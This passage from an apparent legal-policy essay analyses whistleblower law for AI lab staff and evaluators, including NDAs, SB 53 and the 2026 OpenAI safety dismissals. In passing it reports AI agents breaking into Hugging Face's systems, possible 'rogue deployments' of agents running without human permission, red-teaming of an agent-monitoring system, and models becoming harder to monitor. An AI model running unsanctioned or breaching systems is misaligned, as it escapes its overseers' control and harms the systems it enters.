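3. Their sole purpose is "reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

A person can also include a trade secret in a court document filed under seal. The immunity applies to both federal and state trade secret claims. Wallerstein and Stabile say in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* that a recent decision supports this.

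In Case 1, where the lab left a failed test out of its risk report, the researcher can therefore show the result to an official, or to a lawyer first, even if it is a trade secret. The immunity protects any "individual", so it covers contractors and people who work for an outside evaluator.

It leaves out four things that matter to a safety researcher:

- **Lawful dangers.** The researcher in Case 2 suspects no violation and so doesn't meet the third condition.
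- **Other listeners.** Journalists and evaluators are not officials. Nor does the list include foreign governments, so sending a secret to the UK AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office falls outside the immunity.
- **Getting the evidence.** The immunity covers disclosure, and the statute expressly withholds protection from unlawful access to material. Pepper Hamilton (2019) imagines an employee who takes company files, refuses to return them and claims to be immune. That employee could still be liable for how they obtained the files.
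- **Breach of contract.** The text removes liability only under trade secret law, so a lab could still sue over the NDA.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the California Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law, but because of the first omission, the federal immunity doesn't cover any trade secrets in that report. A lab that sued the employee over those secrets would probably be retaliating in breach of SB 53, but nobody appears to have tested whether that would defeat a federal trade secret claim. Congress could close the gap by adding "or a substantial and specific danger" to the third condition.

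Employers must mention the immunity in any contract about confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither can still sue, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who was not told. This penalty is a much weaker incentive than an SEC fine, because it costs the employer nothing unless it sues and wins.

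### What binds staff when the contract is void

A lab can bring a trade secret claim against a researcher even if their NDA is struck down or they never signed one. Employees can owe a duty of secrecy simply because their employer trusted them with the information, and California law treats trade secret and contract claims as separate.

How much this matters depends on what the researcher says. Suppose the researcher in Case 3, who has left the lab, is choosing between three statements to a newspaper:

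| Statement | Non-disparagement clause | NDA | Trade secret law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The company's leaders are reckless" | Forbids it | Probably allows it | Does not apply |
| "Internal tests convinced me that the next model is gravely dangerous" | Forbids it | May forbid it | Probably does not apply |
| The test questions, the model's answers and the scores | Forbids it if it harms the lab's reputation | Forbids it | Probably applies |

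Prison is a less likely risk. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, but prosecutors must prove that the person meant to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit. Someone who only wants to warn the public does not have that aim, though someone who took the evidence to a rival lab might.

### How a court weighs a gag clause

When no statute voids a gag clause, a judge can still refuse to enforce it on public policy grounds. Courts often follow section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under that section, a term is unenforceable if the interest in enforcing it is "clearly outweighed in the circumstances" by a public policy against enforcement. The word "clearly" favors the employer, and California courts have added that a court should void a contract only when the case is "free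 from doubt".

Charles Erhart's dispute with the bank BofI shows how much the outcome depends on who receives the disclosure. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California first listed what the NDA protected: freedom of contract, trade secrets, customers' privacy and other confidential business information. The judge then weighed these against the policy behind the whistleblower laws, separately for each thing Erhart had done.

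| What Erhart did | Result |
|---|---|
| Gave information to the SEC and the bank's main regulator | NDA unenforceable |
| Copied the bank's files | A jury would decide whether this was reasonably necessary to support the allegations |
| Emailed customer data to a relative | A jury would decide whether Erhart reasonably feared that the bank would destroy evidence |
| Allegedly gave confidential information to The New York Times, which Erhart denied | No whistleblower defense if the bank proved it |
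| Included bank information in a public lawsuit | Allowed only as far as reasonably necessary |

The judge reasoned that none of the whistleblower statutes Erhart relied on protected leaks to the media, so they established no public policy in favor of them. That reasoning would count against a researcher who takes even the Case 1 evidence to a newspaper. However, the ruling came before California protected disclosures of "unlawful acts in the workplace" to anyone. If that protection covers misleading safety reports, the statute would void the clause without a judge having to weigh public policy.

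Whistleblowers can also lose a case by taking too many documents. In *Cafasso* (2011), a former General Dynamics employee copied nearly eleven gigabytes of documents after looking only at the file names. The federal appeals court said that even if it recognised an exception for whistleblowers, the exception would not cover such "vast and indiscriminate" copying. A researcher who downloads a whole evaluation folder to prove one failed test would face the same objection.

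In other cases, courts have sided with people who reported wrongdoing to someone able to deal with it. In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), a securities agent refunded a customer for unsuitable investments on condition that the customer keep the matter secret, even from regulators. The customer wrote to the agent's employer anyway, and a California appeals court refused to enforce the promise. *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972) went further. A surveying company had promised to keep its results secret but told a landowner that its client's oil well ran under the landowner's property. A federal appeals court held that the promise could not be used to hide an apparent theft from its victim.

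*Don't Fear NDAs*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, recounts how Joseph Macktal lost a job in the nuclear industry after raising safety concerns, and then signed a settlement restricting what he could say. Macktal made the agreement public, and the Senate held hearings on such settlements in 1989. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later banned them, though the firm mistakenly attributes the ban to the SEC.

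Greka, an oil company, sued its former safety manager, Gary Lowrey, under an NDA after he took documents and alleged many safety and environmental violations. Lowrey used California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets people quickly end weak lawsuits aimed at their speech. Oncidi (2006), in *Greka Integrated, Inc. v. Lowrey, 133 Cal. App. 4th 1572 (2005)*, reports that the courts dismissed the claim early and that Greka had to pay Lowrey's legal fees for the appeal. Dhillon, in *Whistleblowing after Signing a Non-Disclosure Agreement*, infers that reports of illegal conduct to an agency will usually be privileged too. That seems right, but Lowrey won because of testimony he had given under subpoena, so the case offers little support for talking to a reporter.

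The anti-SLAPP law can also apply to public statements on matters of public interest. A lab that sued a researcher over such a statement would have to show early in the case that its claim had some merit, and if it failed, it would normally have to pay the researcher's legal costs. That makes a baseless suit more expensive for the lab, but the outcome still depends on whether the clause is enforceable.

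### Case 3 under the public-policy test

Assume that the contract in Case 3 includes the sentence California requires about unlawful acts, so that no statute voids it.

To defend the non-disparagement clause, the lab can cite freedom of contract, anything it paid for the promise, and its interest in its reputation. But a general warning exposes no trade secrets or customer data, so most of the interests that weighed against Erhart don't apply.

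The researcher would point to the public's interest in avoiding mass death, and to SB 53 as evidence that California wants people to report catastrophic risks even when no one has broken the law. The lab would answer that SB 53 allows such reports only to officials and within the company. It would also argue that it has done nothing illegal, since judges applying the Restatement consider how serious any misconduct was.

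*Denson v. Donald J. Trump for President* (2021) offers the researcher some help. A federal judge in New York struck down a campaign's non-disparagement clause and its NDA because both were so broad and vague. A lifetime ban on any statement that could harm a lab's reputation has similar faults. A court could still rule for either side, and the researcher would be most likely to win over a factual warning about one model.

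The **confidentiality clause** is harder to overcome. The public policy against enforcing it is the same, but the lab's interests are much stronger because test results may reveal what a model can do and how the lab measures it. Courts also worry that without enforceable NDAs, employers will share less information with their own staff. At an AI lab, that could mean fewer people see dangerous results, which is a safety argument for enforcing the clause.

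A judge would therefore probably enforce the NDA against someone who published the results. A judge would be less likely to enforce it against someone whose warning mentioned only the researcher's conclusion, because the lab could be found to have little legitimate interest in hiding that. The decided cases don't settle the point, since they mostly concern suspected wrongdoing.

### Evaluators have NDAs too

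Outside evaluators test models for the labs, often before release, but they usually get access by promising secrecy, which limits what they can tell the public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's output, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR tells staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information and has them practise answering awkward questions. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip, because listeners can work out by elimination what it does have access to.

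Some earlier agreements required METR to submit its reports for approval, but its most ambitious project so far gave it more freedom. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, and the companies had no right to approve the resulting industry-wide report. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that each company could redact its own non-public information or withdraw without anyone being told. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it says its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions.

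METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a company that disliked what METR was finding could have left without the public knowing it had ever taken part.

The law gives outside evaluators little protection. Late amendments to SB 53 excluded them, along with contractors. Ganz and Koch warn in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that an NDA can stop an evaluator from going to a lab's board, a regulator or the public, even if mass harm is imminent. They are right about dangers that break no law. If the evaluator suspects a violation, though, they are too pessimistic about regulators, because Rule 21F-17 and the trade secret immunity both protect individuals who don't work for the company they report. A lab can also punish an evaluator without suing, by giving its next contract to someone else.

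Lab employees might also want to take their concerns to an evaluator, an issue raised by one of OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. None of the American whistleblower laws described so far lists evaluators as permitted recipients. A lab could fix this by adding an exception to its confidentiality terms for a named evaluator that has already promised to protect its secrets. The evaluator would have the expertise that most agencies lack, though each new recipient adds some risk of a leak. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

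### The argument for protecting public warnings

The case for letting employees go public as a last resort has five premises.

Insiders can learn of dangers first because labs use their most capable models internally before releasing them. The 2025 METR essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this internal use can be dangerous too. METR later concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Outsiders learned this only because the companies had agreed to take part in METR's assessment.

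**Internal channels can fail.** The managers who receive a warning may also be responsible for the release date. The Boeing auditors complained internally for months before they talked to a reporter.

**Official channels can fail too.** The court in the Boeing case assumed that the protected listeners had the authority to act. That assumption is often wrong when an AI danger is lawful, because no agency may have the power to stop the release. Agencies may also lack expertise. In a survey by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, every lab employee who responded had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people responded, and people who distrust the government may have been more likely to take part.

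Sometimes the government causes the danger. Tech Policy Press's *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* gives the example of atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people.

**The harm may be irreversible.** Compensation or a later prosecution would do little good after a pandemic. This possibility separates catastrophic risks from most of what companies keep secret, and it makes waiting for a slow investigation much more dangerous.

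**A public warning can change what happens.** The other four premises justify very little without this one, which advocates often take for granted. At least one case supports it well. In 2003, soon after the government warned federal air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, a marshal named Robert MacLean learned that it was saving money by cancelling missions that required overnight hotel stays. He complained to a supervisor and to an inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the decision within a day. It later fired MacLean, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that no statute had prohibited the disclosure, so the federal employees' law could protect it.

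A warning about AI might not work as well. Officials could restore the marshals at once, whereas a lab may doubt the warning or fear falling behind a competitor if it acts. But publicity did make labs withdraw their non-disparagement clauses, so it can influence them.

### What a public warning can damage

The main objection to public warnings is that they can reveal weaknesses to attackers. Until the agency changed its mind, anyone planning a hijacking could learn from MacLean's disclosure that certain flights had no marshals. A lab employee who reveals a weakness in the lab's security would create the same problem. Staff from METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. Publishing the details before OpenAI had fixed them would have helped attackers. METR calls for much stronger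 whistleblower protection but accepts that "transparency does sometimes trade off against security".

Disclosing technical knowledge can be dangerous even when it reveals no security flaw. A researcher who publishes a model's instructions for making a nerve agent, to prove that they are usable, also spreads them. Leaving the instructions out doesn't remove the risk entirely, because naming a model that is already available shows would-be attackers where to get them.

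Warnings can also be wrong. A researcher may have seen only an early version of the model, or may not know about safeguards another team is building. A mistaken alarm can be expensive because investors may react before anyone has tested the claims. Shares in BofI's parent company fell 30% after the press reported Erhart's lawsuit, before any court had examined the allegations. False alarms may also make the public less likely to believe the next warning. An official can ask the lab for its side and check the evidence in private, which newspaper readers can't do.

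These are good reasons to restrict how people warn the public, but they don't justify a complete ban. The security and technical objections concern details that most warnings don't need. The risk of error applies more broadly, but it has to be weighed against the risk of staying silent when the researcher is right.

### Limits that could meet both concerns

A legislature could require employees to tell an official first and wait a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, before going public. That would give the lab and the agency a chance to correct a mistake or fix a vulnerability. The wait would need an exception for imminent danger, like the one in the EU's rule on public disclosure. Otherwise, a lab could release the model before the wait ended. The wait should also end on schedule whether or not the agency replies, since an agency with no power over lawful dangers may not respond to a report of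 one.

The law could also protect warnings without protecting the disclosure of technical details. Employees could describe the kind of danger, how serious they think it is and whom they have told, but not publish model weights, security flaws or instructions for causing harm. Judges already apply a similar idea when they ask whether a whistleblower took more documents than reasonably necessary.

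But readers would have to take the warning largely on trust. An evaluator could help by examining the evidence in confidence and publishing only its conclusion. METR did something close to this in an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, when it told readers that examples missing from the public version had made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned that there was a problem without learning how to exploit it. METR could do this only because Anthropic had given it access, so a law that relied on evaluators would have to let employees approach them without the lab's consent.

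Finally, a legislature could follow Britain in setting stricter conditions for people who go public than for those who report in private.

Under rules like these, the researcher in Case 3 could say that the lab's own tests point to a grave danger, give the date the Attorney General received the evidence, and ask why the release is going ahead. The lab could still sue if the researcher published the test questions.

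## Dismissal, equity and the cost of speaking

An employee freed from every gag clause can still lose their job. Most American workers are employed "at will", which means that their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law forbids that reason.

A lab that fires someone for speaking can cite its information-handling policy rather than the contract. This policy governs who may open which files, which apps staff may use and who must approve contact with outsiders. The company writes these rules alone and can change them overnight. California's whistleblower laws forbid policies that prevent protected reports, but they leave ordinary security rules in place. A researcher gathering evidence of a danger can easily break these rules by copying a file or forwarding a message.

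California judges make an exception to at-will employment for dismissals that violate public policy. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's Supreme Court relied on federal air-safety regulations to allow a claim by a quality inspector who had objected that an aircraft-parts maker was shipping parts that had failed inspection. A researcher fired for objecting to a misleading risk report could rely on SB 53 in the same way. A researcher fired for objecting to a dangerous but lawful practice would have a harder time, because the policy must come from a constitution, statute or regulation.

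### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, became METR's technical contact there. METR published its report in late August. Around October 1, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI has said little about why it dismissed the three researchers. In a statement to The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), it first accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". On October 9 it wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires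 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

The researchers describe three different situations. Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing policies for it as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood.

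Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI models monitorable, which mainly means keeping their written reasoning readable enough for people to catch bad behavior. He says he coordinated with executives and board members, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

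Wang's account involves no outsider. She had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked IT to remove the access once she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and reported it within minutes.

All three deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about possible new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their work. They had also heard rumors about a board memo that someone had shared, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

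Later reports added detail to the company's side. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The company suspected that model designs had reached an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

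Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them as a routine precaution and deleted messages can't be checked. The researchers can't use them to prove their innocence either. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, since its model designs would be valuable to competitors. But it has used one phrase for three kinds of conduct. Its rules on confidential files may have been clear while its rules on talking to METR were still unsettled, in which case each side is partly right. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages.

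The three argue in their letter that the uncertainty itself does damage. If OpenAI can fire people for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier, the remaining staff have to guess what is allowed, much as they would under a vague NDA. The three asked the company to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its September promise of "employee-like access" for evaluators. OpenAI told reporters that it had not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

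Koch and the other two critics find the timing hypocritical. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent evaluator. But a company can work with evaluators and still control what its staff tell them. The criticism is fair only if OpenAI had authorised what the researchers shared, and whether it had is disputed. The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", gives employees no legal rights.

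On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested a promise that it would not fire staff for sharing safety information. They set a deadline of November 13 but, as members of the House minority, could not force an answer. They may be able to in January, when Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas.

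As of early December 2026, none of the three was publicly known to have sued or filed an agency complaint. They generally have up to three years to sue for damages under California's main whistleblower law, and any of them could already have begun private arbitration without leaving a public record.

### Would any law cover them?

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. If Korbak lost his job only for how he talked to METR, the law probably did not protect him, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Proof that he had permission would make the dismissal look unfair, but at-will employment allows unfair dismissals.

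The researchers would have a better case if something they said *inside* OpenAI had contributed to their dismissal. All three worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees under SB 53, which protects employees who warn a manager about catastrophic risk. Balesni might have given such a warning in his talks with executives, since a model that people can't monitor may be more likely to evade its developer's control. But urging a company to join an industry agreement is different from telling it that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger, and no public evidence establishes that he did the latter.

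California also protects employees who give information to a public body that is conducting an investigation. In the week of the dismissals, the state's Attorney General issued a subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. Firing someone for helping that inquiry would be unlawful, though none of the three has publicly said they helped.

On her own version of events, Wang has the weakest claim, because her report that she had opened the wrong email disclosed neither a violation nor a danger. She would have to argue that OpenAI used the email as an excuse and that an earlier, protected warning was the real reason for the decision.

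Federal law offers the researchers less protection. Dodd-Frank would protect them only if they had reported to the SEC before losing their jobs, and no such report is known. Labor law probably doesn't cover their discussions about monitoring models, because those don't concern their own working conditions. Their letter comes closer to being covered, because unclear rules about what can get someone fired are a working condition, but they wrote it after losing their jobs. Current employees who raised the same complaint together would have a stronger claim to protection.

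If the three had worked in London, OpenAI could not have employed them at will. A British employer needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss someone who has served a qualifying period, whether or not that person is a whistleblower.

### The executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned release of AI-generated erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO.

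Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders would find it hard to test the two accounts, since a personnel investigation usually stays private. The law may also not have protected the subject of her objection. If she had told managers that the launch would break a child-protection law, California law would have protected the objection, and a court would have had to decide why OpenAI fired her.

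### Proving the reason

California makes that question easier for the employee. A case has two steps:

1. The employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. It need not have been the main reason.
2. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for a legitimate, independent reason.

In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that the employee doesn't have to prove that the employer's stated reason is false. SB 53 gives covered employees the same two-step test. If the three researchers got past the first step, OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired them for breaking the rule even if they had never made the protected report. Evidence that other staff had sent similar messages and kept their jobs would hurt its case.

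In an earlier dispute, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in 2024 after he shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn* recounts his claim that the company told him it was firing him, rather than giving him a warning, because he had written a memo about security. OpenAI later denied that his concerns led to the dismissal. If an employee could prove that an employer made such a remark about a protected report, the employer would have great difficulty with the second step, because it would have admitted that the leak alone deserved only a warning.

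### What the employee can win

The laws differ in the proof they demand and in what they offer a worker who wins.

| Law | Link to the dismissal | What the employee can win | Fine | Can a contract force arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, including SB 53 | Report contributed to it | Damages, injunction, legal fees | Up to $10,000 per violation | Usually |
| Dodd-Frank | Report to the SEC caused it | Job back, double back pay, legal fees | SEC can seek a penalty | Yes, on the main appeals court rulings |
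| Sarbanes-Oxley | Report contributed to it | Job back, back pay, other losses, legal fees | None for the worker's claim | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | Concerted activity motivated it | Job back, back pay | None | Cannot block a charge to the Board |
| New York section 740 | Retaliation for the report | Injunction, job back, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages | Up to $10,000 | Usually |
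| Britain | Report was the main reason | Compensation without a limit | Rare | No |

Back pay is worth less to AI researchers than it sounds, because courts normally subtract what a worker earns, or could have earned, elsewhere. A researcher on $400,000 a year who finds an equally paid job after six months has lost $200,000 in salary, which Dodd-Frank would double to $400,000. A lab therefore tends to owe less back pay to researchers whom its competitors are eager to hire.

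An injunction could help sooner. A California court can order an employer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and a British tribunal can order it to keep paying a whistleblower until the hearing if the claim looks likely to succeed and the worker applies within seven days. Getting the job back is harder. OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and other employers would make a similar argument to a judge considering reinstatement. Even a researcher who won might not want to return to a team whose managers had checked the researcher's phone.

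### Arbitration

Many American employers require new staff to agree that a private arbitrator will decide any dispute. The arbitrator can often award the same remedies as a judge. But the hearing is usually private, there is no jury, and the loser has very little chance of an appeal.

Employers say arbitration is quicker and cheaper than a trial. A lab could add that it keeps trade secrets out of open court, but that argument is weak because judges can seal sensitive documents without hiding the whole case. Private hearings keep colleagues and regulators from learning that a lab has punished someone for a warning. They also produce few public rulings, so SB 53's unclear terms, such as "covered employee", may stay unclear if arbitrators hear most of the disputes.

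California can't easily stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment. It tried, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that federal arbitration law overrode the ban. Congress can exempt claims from forced arbitration, as it did for whistleblower claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. The pending AI whistleblower bills would do the same for claims brought under them.

### Ten thousand dollars

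California's maximum penalty for a retaliation violation is $10,000, which a company at SB 53's $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers takes in about every ten and a half minutes. The same company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for misstating a catastrophic risk, a hundred times the maximum for retaliating against the employee who reported the misstatement.

The $10,000 penalty is also small compared with the equity an employee may hold. Kokotajlo's was worth nearly $2 million, about 200 times as much. LawAI concludes that the fine will not deter a large developer, though a lawsuit for damages might.

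That depends largely on shares. The researcher in the salary example might also lose $2 million in unvested shares, ten times the lost pay. A court could include the shares in damages, but the researcher would have to prove that they would have stayed until the shares vested, and put a value on shares that may not trade publicly. A new employer's share grant might also reduce the award. The legislature could raise the fine to SB 53's $1 million cap, which would give labs a reason to hesitate however quickly the researcher found work.

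### Pressures outside the contract's gag clauses

The OpenAI equity scandal was about vested shares, which employees had already earned. Unvested shares are a more ordinary source of pressure. A researcher who is fired, or who resigns to speak freely, normally loses them, whether or not a secrecy agreement mentions the loss.

A private lab can also keep a critic out of its share sales, as OpenAI reminded employees who objected to its exit papers. A lab largely loses this power once it lists on a stock market, because staff can then sell on the exchange, subject to insider-trading rules and any initial waiting period. OpenAI's staff can't yet do this.

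Dismissal can do far more harm to researchers whose immigration status depends on their job. A researcher on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Even a strong retaliation claim will take much longer than that, so the researcher may end up following the case from abroad.

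References matter more than usual in a field with so few employers. California forbids a new employer to punish an employee for protected reports made in an earlier job, but a lab that rejects an applicant seldom has to explain why. A public accusation can do more harm than a bad reference. Anyone considering hiring Korbak, Wang or Balesni will know that OpenAI accused them of a breach of trust, whether or not the accusation is true.

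Employers can also retaliate against a whistleblower's relatives. LawAI observes that both spouses often work in AI in the San Francisco Bay Area, yet SB 53 doesn't protect a whistleblower's family. The EU Directive does cover relatives who could suffer retaliation at work.

A worker may need to pay for legal advice before saying anything, when there is no dismissal to sue over and there may never be a claim. Laws that make a losing employer pay the worker's fees help only after the worker has won. Some lawyers work for a share of the damages, but they have less reason to take a case brought mainly to get a warning heard.

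### Awards and legal defense funds

A whistleblower award can offset some of these losses. The SEC pays awards of 10 to 30% of the penalty, so replacing $2 million in lost equity would take a penalty of about $7 million to $20 million. SB 53 has no award program. If California paid the same share of a $1 million penalty, the employee would receive $100,000 to $300,000.

Awards depend on a penalty, so the researcher in Case 2, who reports a lawful danger, would get nothing however serious the danger was. Awards also arrive years after the salary is lost. Employers object that the money attracts weak tips and tempts people to let a violation grow before they report it. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, which partly answers the second objection. For catastrophic risks, a fixed payment for a well-founded report might work better than a share of a fine, but an agency would have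 to judge which reports deserved it, and few agencies have the expertise.

Legal defense funds can help a whistleblower even without a violation or a penalty. A charity could pay for a lawyer in all three example cases, including the public warning in Case 3. It could not realistically replace lost equity, because compensating a few researchers with losses like Kokotajlo's would exhaust most funds. Donors might also favor warnings that suit their own views. If a competing lab or its investors contributed, the employer would quickly call the whistleblower a paid opponent.

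A fund would probably do the most good by paying for legal advice before anyone speaks. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI is about how he talked to METR, and American law gives him little help with that even if his account is accurate. A few hours with a lawyer cost much less than a lawsuit, and could lead a researcher with the same concern to put it in writing to a manager or the Attorney General first.
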